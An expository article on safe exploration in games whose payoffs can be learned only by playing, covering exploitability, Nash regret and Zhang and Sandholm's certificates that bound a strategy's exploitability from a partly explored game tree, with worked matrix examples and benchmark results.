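# Safe exploration in games that can be learned only by playing them

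## What it means to learn a game only by playing it

Game theory studies situations in which several players make choices and the result for each player depends on all the choices together. Textbook treatments begin with a full description of the game: who moves when, what each player can see, how likely each chance event is, and the payoff of every outcome. In an unknown game, at least one player lacks that description. This learner, nearly always a computer program in this literature, knows little more than which actions it may take. It has to work out the payoffs, the chance probabilities or the opponent's options from what happens when it plays. Safe exploration in such games concerns guarantees about how much the learner can lose while it is learning and how far anyone can trust the strategy it ends up with.

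Unknown games are fairly common. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, point out that people have written complete game models only for artificial games of boards, cards and dice, or for heavily simplified versions of real situations. For anything more complicated, building a simulator is usually easier than filling in a payoff table. The simulator runs whatever strategies its users enter and returns a result, but nobody can work out the best strategy just by reading its code.

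### War games, order books and strangers

Military planners already work this way. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a typical war game, in which a human analyst writes a plan for how different weapons platforms might behave, codes it into the AFSIM simulator, and examines the output to see which did best. A team at the laboratory has tried language models in the analyst's role, in a scenario with two friendly players and one enemy. Later that year, Johns Hopkins APL (2025) announced a dedicated lab, whose staff say it could potentially run hundreds of war games within days.

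Atlatl, a much simpler combat simulator, gives a better idea of what a learner sees. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) used a version for its experiments in which a side earns 24 points per phase for controlling the map's only city hexagon, gains a point for each point of damage to enemy units, and loses a point for each point of damage to its own. These rules are known, but a plan's score against a particular enemy depends on how a long series of moves by both sides plays out. To find that score, one has to run the game to its end. Each complete run is called a playthrough.

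Payoffs are more thoroughly hidden in financial simulations. In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Frey and colleagues (2025) built a simulated exchange in which two trading programs learn at the same time. One is a market maker, which offers both to buy and to sell and tries to profit from the difference in price. The other must trade a set quantity within a fixed period as cheaply as it can. At every step the simulator shuffles the programs' orders, adds a stream of real historical orders and matches compatible buy and sell orders. Prices result from this process and rewards depend on the prices, so there is no payoff table to look up. Because the historical orders are recorded, the traders who placed them cannot react to what the learning programs do. Wellman and colleagues warn that a simulation model is still a model, so a strategy that is safe inside the simulator is safe outside it only to the extent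 that the two games match.

Sometimes there is no simulator, and players can experiment only in real play. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) describes two firms that compete for the same customers every week, perhaps one by cutting prices and the other by offering a better warranty. Neither knows beforehand how a given pair of offers will affect its sales, and each experiment is a week of real trade. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives the example of a computer network's defender, who does not know at the outset how likely each defensive measure is to detect each kind of attack and must learn this from real intrusions.

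### A game small enough to solve by hand

Most of the ideas needed for these cases already appear in a game with one round and two actions a side. The two players choose at the same moment. One picks a row and the other a column, and a payoff matrix lists what the row player receives for each combination:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning the column player loses whatever the row player gains. The learner is the row player throughout, and all numbers are its rewards.

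If the learner always picks row 1, an opponent who notices will answer with column 2, and the learner gets −1 every time. Always picking row 2 is no better, because column 1 answers it, again for −1. The way out is a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among the actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose the learner plays row 1 with probability *p*. Its expected reward is then

- against column 1: 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1
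- against column 2: −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p*

The first expression rises with *p* and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they meet, at *p* = 0.4, where both equal 0.2. An opponent who mixes columns only averages these two numbers, so cannot push the learner below 0.2 either.

This 0.2 is the value of the game, also called the safety level, which is the highest expected reward a player can guarantee against every opponent. The column player can hold the learner to 0.2 by playing column 1 with probability 0.4. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that the highest expected reward one player can guarantee always equals the lowest limit the other can impose in a finite zero-sum game, provided both players may randomise. The learner's and column player's strategies here form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

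A strategy's exploitability is how far its expected reward against its worst opponent falls below the value of the game. The exploitability of each of four strategies in the example is as follows.

| Learner's strategy | Against column 1 | Against column 2 | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 with probability 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Each row with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
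| Always row 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Always row 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.2 |

A test match can easily rank strategies wrongly. Against an opponent who plays column 1 four times out of five, always playing row 1 earns an average of 1.4 a round, while the equilibrium strategy still earns 0.2. Always playing row 1 comes out far ahead even though it is one of the two most exploitable strategies in the table. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability because evaluation against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but are themselves exploitable.

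A related quantity, the equilibrium gap, is the most that a player could gain by changing strategy if no one else changed theirs. If both players in the example choose evenly at random, the learner averages 0.25. The learner could raise this to 0.5 by switching to row 1, and the column player could lower it to 0 by switching to column 2, so each has a gap of 0.25. Exploitability is measured against the game's value, and it is 0.2 for the learner and 0.3 for the column player. The two gaps and the two exploitabilities each sum to 0.5. Researchers who study zero-sum games often report that sum as a single gap, but some report the average over the players, which here is 0.25, so anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

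### Games that unfold in moves

A war game or a hand of poker has more than one move, so a matrix of complete plans would be impractically large. The usual description is a game tree, which contains all possible courses of play. From a single root, it branches at every decision and every chance event, with payoffs at the ends of the branches. Some positions look identical to the player whose turn it is, because that player may not have seen the opponent's cards or last order. A group of such positions is an information set, and a strategy must assign the same action probabilities to every position in it.

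The small matrix game also fits this form. The learner chooses its row first, and the opponent then chooses a column without seeing the row. The opponent has two positions, one after each row, in a single information set. If the opponent can see the learner's choice, the two positions become separate information sets. The opponent then answers row 1 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1, and the value drops from 0.2 to −1 even though the payoffs are the same. A learner that knows every payoff but misjudges what the opponent can see may therefore be badly wrong about what it can guarantee.

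Game trees also grow quickly. In Goofspiel, two players bid for a series of prizes. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) tests a version with only six prizes, whose tree has 2,006,323 positions.

### Three kinds of access

What a learner can guarantee depends heavily on how it may interact with the game. The least restrictive arrangement lets it query any position. Zhang and Sandholm assume a function that takes any history of moves and returns the player to move, the legal actions and bounds on the payoffs still reachable. If chance moves next, the function also returns one sampled outcome. A learner can therefore examine a position deep in the game tree without first playing its way there.

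Zhang and Sandholm (2020) observe in a follow-up, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, that most simulators instead make the players start from the root and let chance affect the path. In their second model, the learner therefore explores through complete playthroughs. For each one, it picks strategies for all players and sees what lies along the resulting path. If an interesting position lies behind a chance event with probability one in a thousand, the learner will need a thousand playthroughs on average to see it once. It still loses only time, because it is playing against itself for no real stakes.

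Learning is hardest when the learner controls only one player and the opponent may know almost everything. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yuheng Zhang, 2026) analyses a matrix game in which the opponent can use the true payoffs, the whole history of play and the learner's current mixed strategy when choosing a column. Only the outcome of the learner's random draw stays hidden until both have moved. Most opponents know less, but a guarantee that holds against this one also holds against less informed ones.

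A learner that controls only one player also has less control over what it finds out. Maiti and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors against someone who never plays rock, so the learner never sees the payoffs in the rock column. In the running example, as long as the opponent keeps playing column 2, the learner can't see either payoff in column 1, whatever it tries.

Learning also depends on what the learner sees after each round. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the reward for the action it took, not what other actions would have earned. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler learns nothing about the machines they don't play. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In informed play the learner also sees the opponent's action; in uninformed play it does not. In the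 running example, a reward of −1 means that the opponent played column 2 if the learner played row 1, but column 1 if the learner played row 2. An uninformed learner who does not yet know the matrix cannot tell that these identical rewards came from different columns. Maiti and colleagues note that ride-sharing companies are in roughly this position, since a company can observe how a day went without knowing how its competitor matched riders with drivers.

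### Two things that go by the name of safety

Zhang and Sandholm's safety guarantees apply to the exploitability of the learner's final strategy, regardless of what happened during learning. A program with its own simulator may play ten million terrible games and still succeed if its final strategy has exploitability near zero. Success is hard to verify, because computing exploitability directly requires a best response over the whole game, which the learner does not have. Certificates are meant to solve this problem by bounding exploitability using only the explored part of the tree.

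A firm in a live market needs something different, namely small losses while it is still learning. Researchers measure these against a benchmark. Regret is the total reward missed compared with the best single strategy in hindsight. Nash regret, which O'Donoghue and colleagues used for games with an unknown matrix, takes the value of the game as its benchmark instead:

Nash regret after *T* rounds = *T* × (value of the game) − (expected total reward over the *T* rounds)

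Suppose that the opponent in the example plays column 1 for 100 rounds while the learner keeps to its equilibrium mix. The learner's expected score is 20 points. Always playing row 1 would have earned 200, so its regret is 180. Its Nash regret is 0, because the game's value over 100 rounds is also 20 points. Nash regret never exceeds regret, because the best strategy in hindsight earns at least as much as an equilibrium strategy would have, and an equilibrium strategy would have earned at least the value in every round.

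Maiti and colleagues argue, with good reason, that the value is the fairer benchmark. In rock-paper-scissors, they construct an opponent who causes the learner substantial regret while giving the learner a fixed amount of reward each round. In the example of the two firms, this would be like a company that could have had half the market settling for a quarter to make its rival regret not taking even more. A self-interested competitor has no reason to do that. But against a weak opponent, a learner with zero Nash regret may miss out on a lot of reward, and if the goal is to collect it, ordinary regret is the better measure.

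A learner that is safe in one sense may not be safe in the other. For example, a learner that always plays row 1 against an opponent who always plays column 1 earns 2 a round, and after 100 rounds its Nash regret is −180, which is a surplus. But its strategy still has exploitability 1.2, and the surplus will start to shrink if the opponent changes columns. The two measures agree only if the opponent plays the best reply to the learner's mix in every round, because each round's expected shortfall then equals the exploitability of the strategy in use. Theorists therefore insist on bounds that hold against every opponent, since a good record against one opponent is weak evidence of either kind of safety.

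### Why nothing protects the first round

Suppose the learner knows only the names of its own actions, row 1 and row 2. It has seen nothing before the first round, so it opens with the same mix in every game. Suppose that mix happens to be the ideal 0.4. If the two rows of the matrix are swapped, the ideal probability becomes 0.6, and 0.4 earns −0.2 in the worst case, which is 0.4 below the value. An even mix falls 0.2 short in both versions, and every other mix falls further short in at least one. Multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 raises the even mix's shortfall to 200 without changing what the learner knows. Payoffs can be scaled up indefinitely, so no limit on the first round's loss holds for every game.

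An individual later round is no safer than an earlier one, because the opponent can play column 2 a thousand times, until the learner has settled on row 2, and then switch to a column whose payoffs the learner has never seen.

One response is to guarantee only the learner's average reward. If the learner in the original example falls short by the full 1.2 in each of its first 100 rounds and matches the value from then on, it stays 120 points behind. Over 100,000 rounds, that averages 0.0012 a round. In *As Safe As It Gets* (2008), Kuminov and Tennenholtz noted that others had already proved that some method brings the average reward to the safety level in any repeated game, even for a learner who never sees the opponent's actions, though the method was highly inefficient. This kind of guarantee allows heavy early losses, so it is useful to a trader with enough money to absorb them but not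 to one who would go bankrupt in the first week.

A learner may instead know something about the game beforehand, most commonly bounds on the payoffs. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that every expected payoff lies between 0 and 1, and Yuheng Zhang assumes a range from −1 to 1. A learner who knows that the example's payoffs lie between −1 and 2 can be sure that no round will leave it more than 3 points below the value. This guarantee is crude, but it holds from the first move. Without any bounds, Zhang and Sandholm call even estimating a game from samples hopeless, because any number of samples may have missed a rarely reached branch with an infinite expected payoff.

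A strategy that the learner already trusts is more useful than bounds. A learner with good reason to trust the 0.4 mix, but no knowledge of the matrix behind it, can collect 0.2 a round from the start and experiment by departing from the mix a little at a time.

All of this assumes that one round doesn't change the game played in the next. That assumption can fail in games that move from one situation to another, so Kuminov and Tennenholtz give their learner a reset action, which has a payoff of 0 and returns the game to its starting point from anywhere. They note that learning is impossible without it, since a single untried action might trap the learner permanently in a worse part of the game.

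## Proving a strategy safe from a partly explored game

A learner that practises in its own simulator needs a way to decide when to stop, but it cannot compute its exploitability directly without the whole game tree. Zhang and Sandholm point out that the guarantees of sampling-based learning methods are vacuous until the method has visited at least as many information sets as the game contains. The certificates in their 2020 paper account for the unexplored part of the tree using only bounds on its possible payoffs.

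### Solving the cut tree twice

For a two-player zero-sum game, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the positions explored so far and cut the tree below them. Each position where exploration stopped becomes a cut end.
2. Give every cut end a lower and an upper bound on the learner's payoff. Every course of play that continues from there must pay something between the two. The tree with these bounds attached is the partly explored game, or "pseudogame" in Zhang and Sandholm's wording.
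3. Solve this game once with every cut end paying its lower bound, and once with every cut end paying its upper bound. Each version is an ordinary game with all its payoffs filled in, so any standard solver will do. Call the two values *L* and *U*.
4. Take the learner's equilibrium strategy from the lower-bound version and the opponent's from the upper-bound version.

Because both players have prepared for the worst, the learner's strategy earns at least *L* against any opponent, and the opponent's strategy holds any learner to at most *U*. The true value of the game therefore lies between *L* and *U*. The two players' exploitabilities add up to at most *U* − *L*, so the learner's exploitability alone is also at most *U* − *L*. The partly explored game and the pair of strategies together form a certificate. If *U* equals *L*, the strategies are an exact equilibrium of the whole game, including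 its unexplored parts.

### A third row that nobody has tried

Suppose the learner in the earlier 2×2 game, whose value is 0.2, discovers that it has a third row. It has never played this row, but it knows some limits on the payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |
| **Row 3 (untried)** | between −1 and 0.1 | between −1 and 0.1 |

In the lower-bound version, row 3 always has a payoff of −1, so the learner keeps its old mix, playing row 1 with probability 0.4, and *L* = 0.2. In the upper-bound version, row 3 always has a payoff of 0.1. If the opponent plays column 1 with probability 0.4, the expected payoff is 0.2 for rows 1 and 2 and 0.1 for row 3, so *U* = 0.2 as well. Because the gap between *L* and *U* is 0, the learner can prove, without ever trying row 3, that its old mix is exactly optimal in the three-row game.

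If the payoffs in row 3 could be as high as 2, that row gives 2 in the upper-bound version whatever the opponent does, so *U* = 2 and the gap is 1.8. The old mix still guarantees 0.2, but the learner can't tell how much more another strategy could guarantee. Suppose the learner explores row 3 and finds payoffs of 1 and 0. The game's value rises to 1/3, which the learner can guarantee by playing row 3 two thirds of the time and row 2 otherwise. The old mix therefore has an exploitability of about 0.13.

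An untried column would be more worrying, because the opponent chooses the column. Suppose the game has two rows again, but also a third column whose payoffs could lie anywhere between −1 and 2. In the lower-bound version the opponent always plays column 3, and *L* falls to −1. In the upper-bound version the opponent never plays it, and *U* stays at 0.2. The gap is 1.2, and this time the learner can't even be sure of getting 0.2. The gap would close without exploration only if the learner knew that column 3 never pays it less than 0.2.

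### Why the unexplored part cannot break the bound

The worst case is an opponent who knows the whole game and picks the most damaging reply to the learner's strategy. If play ends inside the explored part, the payoffs are exact. Otherwise it passes through a cut end, and the learner gets at least the lower bound there, whatever happens afterward. The opponent can therefore do no more damage than in the lower-bound version of the game, where the learner is guaranteed *L*. The learner can even act arbitrarily in positions it has never seen, because the lower bound already covers its worst possible play there.

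The same argument works for any number of players and for games that are not zero-sum. In general form, Zhang and Sandholm's bound for each player is

equilibrium gap ≤ (payoff of the player's best reply, with cut ends at their upper bounds) − (payoff of the player's actual strategy, with cut ends at their lower bounds)

A best reply in the real game can't beat the first term, and the strategy's real payoff can't fall below the second.

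Checking a certificate takes little computation. To find a player's best reply to fixed opponents, a program works from the ends of the tree back to the root, weighting each payoff by the probability that chance and the other players lead there. At each information set, it adds up the weighted payoffs for every action and keeps the action with the highest total. It handles each position once, so the time is linear in the number of positions. *When Are We Near Nash?* (2026) reports that computing an exact equilibrium gap takes one such pass per player over the game tree. With a certificate, the pass covers only the explored part. Someone who distrusts the learner can check its strategy without repeating the search, provided they accept the recorded payoffs and bounds.

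Producing the strategies takes more work, but if the game is zero-sum, it still takes only polynomial time in the size of the explored part. An approximate solver also works, but if it stops within ε′ of equilibrium, the certified gap grows by 2ε′. Outside zero-sum games, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Zhang and Sandholm therefore search for certificates only in the zero-sum case.

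### Deciding where to look next

The bound in a certificate is valid however the learner chose which positions to explore, whether by following a neural network, a human expert's hunches or a random walk. But a poor choice of positions leaves a wide gap.

Zhang and Sandholm's own algorithm begins with the root as the only cut end and solves the game with both sets of bounds. It then takes each player's strategy from that player's optimistic model, the version most favourable to them. This is the upper-bound version for the learner and the lower-bound version for the opponent. The algorithm expands every cut end that this pair of strategies reaches with positive probability, then solves the game again. When the pair reaches no cut end, the algorithm stops and returns the cautious strategies described earlier.

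Take the three-row game again, with row 3 capped at 0.1 and the other payoffs bounded only by −1 and 2. Expanding the root reveals three rows, all of them cut ends. The learner's optimistic strategy picks a row that might yield 2. Suppose the solver returns row 1. Expanding it reveals payoffs of 2 and −1. Row 2 might still yield 2 against both columns, so the algorithm expands it next. With both rows known, the optimistic strategy is the 0.4 mix, which never reaches row 3, so the search ends. If row 3 could have yielded 2, the algorithm would have expanded it instead of stopping.

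The stopping rule relies on the theorem that a partly explored game contains an exact certificate if and only if it has a pair of optimistic strategies that reaches no cut end. Half of the proof goes as follows. The learner's optimistic strategy is an equilibrium strategy of the upper-bound version, so the pair gives the learner at least *U* there. The opponent's is an equilibrium strategy of the lower-bound version, so the same pair gives the learner at most *L* there. If *U* is greater than *L*, the pair's payoff differs between the two versions. The versions differ only at the cut ends, so the pair must reach at least one of them. The algorithm therefore has a cut end to expand as long as *U* is greater than *L*.

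The theorem also means that the algorithm rarely continues once it has a proof. It can do so only when a game has several optimistic pairs and the solver returns one that reaches a cut end. The certificate is then larger than necessary but still correct. A more obvious rule, expanding every cut end that either player's cautious strategy plays towards, can keep exploring after the proof is complete.

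Zhang and Sandholm use linear programming, which returns exact solutions and can restart with little computation after a small change to the tree. Faster iterative solvers tend to leave a little probability on every action, so their strategies would reach every point where the explored tree is cut off, and the algorithm would expand them all. In their follow-up paper, Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that repeated exact solves severely restrict the method in practice.

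In a game with one player and no chance events, the algorithm is equivalent to A* search, the standard method for finding a shortest route using an optimistic estimate of the distance left. In a game with two players who see everything, it is a version of alpha-beta search, which chess programs have long used to skip moves that cannot affect the result. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, saw the paper's core as an extension of alpha-beta search to games with hidden information. Another found the technique close to existing optimisation methods and objected that it has no guarantee on running time.

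### Goofspiel, poker and an infinite tree

Zhang and Sandholm tested the algorithm on small benchmark games and always ran it until the gap was exactly 0. In their *k*-rank Goofspiel, the prizes are worth 1 to *k* points and come up in increasing order. Each player bids on them with the numbers 1 to *k*, using each number once. The higher bid wins the prize, and the players learn who won but not what the other bid. In an open version, the second player sees the first player's bid before bidding. In a random version, the prizes come up in random order. Leduc is a small poker game in which each player holds one private card and both share one card on the table.

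| Game | Positions in the tree | Explored by the algorithm | Left after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-rank Goofspiel, open | 55,731 | 2,593 (4.7%) | 763 (1.4%) |
| 6-rank Goofspiel, open | 2,006,323 | 21,948 (1.1%) | 4,438 (0.2%) |
| 5-rank Goofspiel | 55,731 | 11,415 (20.5%) | 8,518 (15.3%) |
| 6-rank Goofspiel | 2,006,323 | 266,756 (13.3%) | 171,343 (8.5%) |
| 5-rank Goofspiel, random | 8,530,656 | 1,854,858 (21.7%) | 1,388,172 (16.3%) |
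| 5-rank Leduc | 197,736* | 26,306 (13.3%) | 12,923 (6.5%) |
| 13-rank Leduc | 3,578,472* | 337,312 (9.4%) | 105,769 (3.0%) |

*Positions with at most 12 consecutive raises; the full tree is infinite.

The last column gives the size of the certificate after Zhang and Sandholm removed the positions that the proof does not need.

Games with hidden information require more exploration. In 6-rank Goofspiel, the algorithm explored twelve times as many positions when the bids were hidden, even though both versions have trees of the same size. Chance also increases the exploration needed, because any fixed pair of strategies then leads to more positions.

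The explored share of the tree shrinks slowly as the games grow. From five ranks to six, the ordinary Goofspiel tree becomes 36 times larger and the explored part 23 times larger. If that relation held up to a tree of a trillion positions, a certificate would still contain tens of billions of positions, though this is a long extrapolation. These experiments show that exact proofs from partial exploration are possible in games with hidden information, but they are weaker evidence that such proofs are feasible for a full-size war game.

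The most surprising result came from Leduc poker, in which Zhang and Sandholm allowed unlimited raises, making the game tree infinite and the payoffs unbounded. The algorithm still found exact certificates, and it never expanded a position beyond 12 consecutive raises. The game therefore has an equilibrium that players can prove optimal without examining longer sequences of raises.

Infinite bounds needed special treatment because a linear program can't contain an infinite payoff. If an unexplored line of play might give the learner an infinite payoff, the opponent in the learner's optimistic model will avoid that line whenever the learner has any chance of reaching that payoff. Zhang and Sandholm first solve the game as though the opponent could not enter such lines, then check whether the opponent would gain by entering one. Where it would, they add an infinitesimal probability to the learner's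 moves towards the infinite payoff, which is enough to keep the opponent out.

### How small a certificate can be

An equilibrium only has to withstand one player deviating at a time, so a certificate for it can leave out every position that is reachable only if both players deviate. In a matrix game, the remaining cells are those in the rows the learner uses or the columns the opponent uses. An equilibrium that uses few actions can therefore be certified from few payoffs.

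In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) consider a matrix of defender and attacker programs in which filling each cell takes many simulator runs. Their test matrices have 21 programs on each side, or 441 cells. In one of these games, the equilibrium uses two programs on each side, so the cross has 21 × 2 + 21 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 80 cells. In another, a version of Colonel Blotto, where two commanders divide soldiers among several fields, the equilibrium uses twelve on each side. The cross then has 360 cells, and simulating the entire matrix means filling only 81 more.

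Perfect-information games, in which both players see everything, always have small certificates if there is no chance, the players alternate turns, every position offers the same number of options, and every game lasts the same number of moves. To prove that a player can secure a certain result, it is enough to give one good move at each of that player's turns and cover every possible reply, so only half the levels of the tree branch. If the tree has *N* end positions, the proof needs about √*N* of them, and alpha-beta search finds it if it always tries the best move first. The open Goofspiel results fit this pattern well. After trimming, the certificates for four, five and six ranks are all about three times the square root of the tree size.

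*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) gives a proof of this kind for Othello, showing that perfect play leads to a draw even though the game has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions. Takizawa first predicted the result of every position with 50 empty squares. A program used these predictions to choose a set of positions that would together prove the draw if the predictions were right. It then narrowed the work to positions with 36 empty squares, which a modified Othello engine solved exactly. When a result contradicted a prediction, the program used it to choose further positions, and continued until none were left. The proof required far fewer positions than earlier researchers had expected.

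One-round games with hidden choices also have certificates of about √*N* cells, but only approximate ones. In an *n* × *n* matrix with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, there is always a pair of strategies with an equilibrium gap of at most ε in which each player mixes over roughly (log *n*)/ε² actions. The cross for these strategies has roughly *n*(log *n*)/ε² of the matrix's *n*² cells. This saves little in small games. With 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 690 actions, ignoring constants, so the cross covers most of the matrix.

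An exact certificate may need every cell, because in some matrices the only equilibrium uses all the rows and columns. *Query-Efficient Algorithm to Find all Nash Equilibria* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that finds every equilibrium of an *n* × *n* matrix with about *nk*⁵ look-ups, apart from logarithmic factors, if equilibria use at most *k* actions per player. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, that bound beats reading the whole matrix only if *k* is 3 or less. *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues, 2023) shows that finding an exact equilibrium is essentially as hard as querying the whole matrix, even when each query reveals the expected payoffs of all of a player's actions against a chosen mix of the opponent's actions.

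Unlike these two cases, games with several moves and some hidden information can need more than about √*N* positions. Zhang and Sandholm give an example, but they also prove that about √*N* positions are enough for approximate certificates when the players learn very little during the game.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In a version with *T* rounds, each round is worth 1/*T* of a point. After every round, player 2 learns what player 1 chose, but player 1 never learns what player 2 chose. Player 2 can watch for patterns, so player 1 has to stay close to random throughout, spreading its play almost evenly over all 2^*T* sequences of heads and tails.

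This prevents a certificate from leaving out much of the tree. In player 2's optimistic model, player 2 wins all the remaining rounds from each cut end, when it can really expect to win only about half. Because player 1 reaches nearly every branch with similar probability, these small overestimates add up. The total stays below ε only if exploration covers most branches until the fraction of rounds remaining is proportional to ε. A certificate therefore needs on the order of *N*^(1−*c*ε) positions for some constant *c*, and this number approaches the size of the whole tree as ε shrinks. With 20 rounds, the tree has about a trillion end positions, while √*N* would be only about a million.

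### Small certificates that are hard to find

Even when a small certificate exists, a learner may have no practical way of finding it. Zhang and Sandholm show that, even given the complete game tree, it is NP-hard to find the smallest certificate or one within a factor of order log *N* of the smallest. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do either in polynomial time.

Their proof turns set cover, a standard hard problem, into a game. Set cover asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. In the game, player 2 may leave at the start for a small fixed loss. If it stays, player 1 secretly picks a set, and player 2 then names an element. Player 1 wins if the element is in the set. A certificate that player 2 should leave must include sets that together cover every element, because player 2 might otherwise win by naming an element they miss. The smallest certificate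 thus corresponds to the smallest cover. This matters little in practice, since a learner rarely needs the smallest certificate and can use one of reasonable size.

A learner that can only query a black box faces a more serious limit, which holds whether or not P equals NP. Suppose a game contains a secret string of *n* bits. Player 1 enters a string one bit at a time and wins if it matches the secret string. Otherwise, player 2 chooses who wins. A certificate that player 1 can win needs only the path to the secret string, but the positions along the way give no information about which path that is. Any algorithm has to expand on the order of 2^*n* positions before it finds that path, which is about a billion positions for a path of 30 moves. So no black-box method can always run in time less than exponential in the size of the smallest certificate.

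In an infinite game, Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm might follow an unprofitable branch forever. They suggest also expanding the shallowest cut end in each round, so that the algorithm eventually finds a finite certificate if one exists. The worst-case time is still exponential, but by the secret-string argument, no method can avoid that.

### Bounds that have to be right

A certificate can be trusted only if its payoff bounds are correct. Loose bounds only mean more exploration. In the three-row game, suppose the learner is told that row 3 never gives a payoff above 0.1, when its payoffs are really 1 and 0. The certificate then shows a gap of 0, but the true exploitability of the 0.4 mix is about 0.13. The algorithm will not catch the error, because the false bound keeps it from trying row 3. A mistake about the opponent's options can lead to larger losses. If the learner uses a lower bound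 of 0.2 for a third column whose payoff is really −1, its certified strategy can lose a point in every round.

Good bounds are easiest to get when points accumulate under fixed rules. In the Atlatl combat simulator, with five phases left, holding the city can add at most 5 × 24 = 120 points, and the strength of the surviving units limits the points from damage. Chess has no running score, and either side could still win from almost any unfinished position if the other played badly enough, so correct bounds range from a loss to a win until the game is nearly over. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how common it is for simulators to supply bounds. The certificates also assume that the probabilities of chance events are known exactly, but a learner that has to estimate them from play has only approximate values.

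A program can play extremely well without a proven bound on its exploitability. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Like the certificate algorithm, Obscuro builds a partial tree and skips positions that neither player's current strategy leads to. But it uses the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the values of positions at the ends of the tree. Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program, but its search tree can't be used to bound its exploitability, because the true value of an unexplored position may be higher or lower than the estimate.

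Lanier and colleagues use a learned model to predict the payoffs of cells they have not simulated and to help choose which ones to simulate next. To certify the resulting equilibrium, they discard the predictions and assign each player the maximum possible payoff in every unsimulated cell, because no amount of data from simulated cells can limit how wrong the model is about the others.

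## Certificates when chance must be estimated from play

The certificates described so far need exact chance probabilities and a simulator that can open any position on request. In their follow-up paper, Zhang and Sandholm drop both requirements. The learner explores only through complete playthroughs. The simulator still gives correct payoff limits at each position the learner reaches, but the learner must estimate the probability of each chance outcome by counting how often it occurs.

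Probabilities estimated from counts are inexact, so a proof that relies on them can fail after an unusual run of outcomes. Zhang and Sandholm therefore use a slightly weaker guarantee. After *t* playthroughs, the learner must have a pair of strategies and a bound on their equilibrium gap, and the probability that the bound is wrong must fall at least as fast as some inverse power of *t*.

### Widening the bounds at chance events

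Their method produces a series of partly explored games, one after each playthrough, which they call a confidence sequence. It starts with the root alone and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a strategy for each player and play one game.
2. Add every position on the path to the tree, with its available moves as new cut ends.
3. Update the observed frequency of each outcome at the chance events on the path.
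4. At every chance event *h* in the tree, use the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, then raise the upper payoff bound and reduce the lower one by ρ(*h*) times the range of payoffs still reachable from *h*.

The radius ρ(*h*) is

ρ(*h*) = √( (|A_h| log 2 + log(*t*² · C_t · *n*)) / (2*t*_h) )

where

- |A_h| is the number of possible outcomes at *h*
- *t*_h is the number of times the learner has reached *h*
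- *t* is the total number of playthroughs
- C_t is the number of chance events in the explored tree
- *n* is the number of players, and the logarithms are natural.

Suppose that in the running 2×2 game, the payoff of 2 for row 1 against column 1 is really the average of a chance event that pays 5 or −1 with equal probability. The learner does not know this probability. The other three payoffs are fixed, so three playthroughs reveal them, and the learner can send all the others through the uncertain cell. There are two outcomes, one chance event and two players, so after 1,000 visits the radius is √(15.9 / 2,000), or about 0.089. After 100,000 visits it is √(25.1 / 200,000), or about 0.011. The payoff range is 6. If the learner has seen both outcomes equally often, it can prove the following:

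| Visits | Radius | Bounds on the cell's payoff | *L* | *U* | Provable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 1.47 to 2.53 | 0.104 | 0.277 | 0.173 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 1.93 to 2.07 | 0.189 | 0.211 | 0.022 |

A hundred times as many visits shrink the radius by a factor of eight instead of ten, because log *t* also grows. The radius is much larger for rarely visited events. If the learner reaches an event only seven times in 1,000 playthroughs, the radius is above 1, so the widened bounds are looser than the limits the simulator gave at the start.

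The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. If each outcome had a fixed payoff, the observed average would differ from the true mean by more than ρ times the range with probability at most 2·exp(−2*t*_h ρ²). But the payoffs depend on what the players do after the chance event, and the learner chooses those strategies after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for every possible assignment of payoffs to outcomes. Only the extreme assignments need to be checked, in which each outcome has either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. There are 2^|A_h| of these, which is why |A_h| log 2 appears in the formula. The formula includes C_t and *n* because the bounds must hold at every chance event and for every player, and *t*² makes the probability of error fall as play continues.

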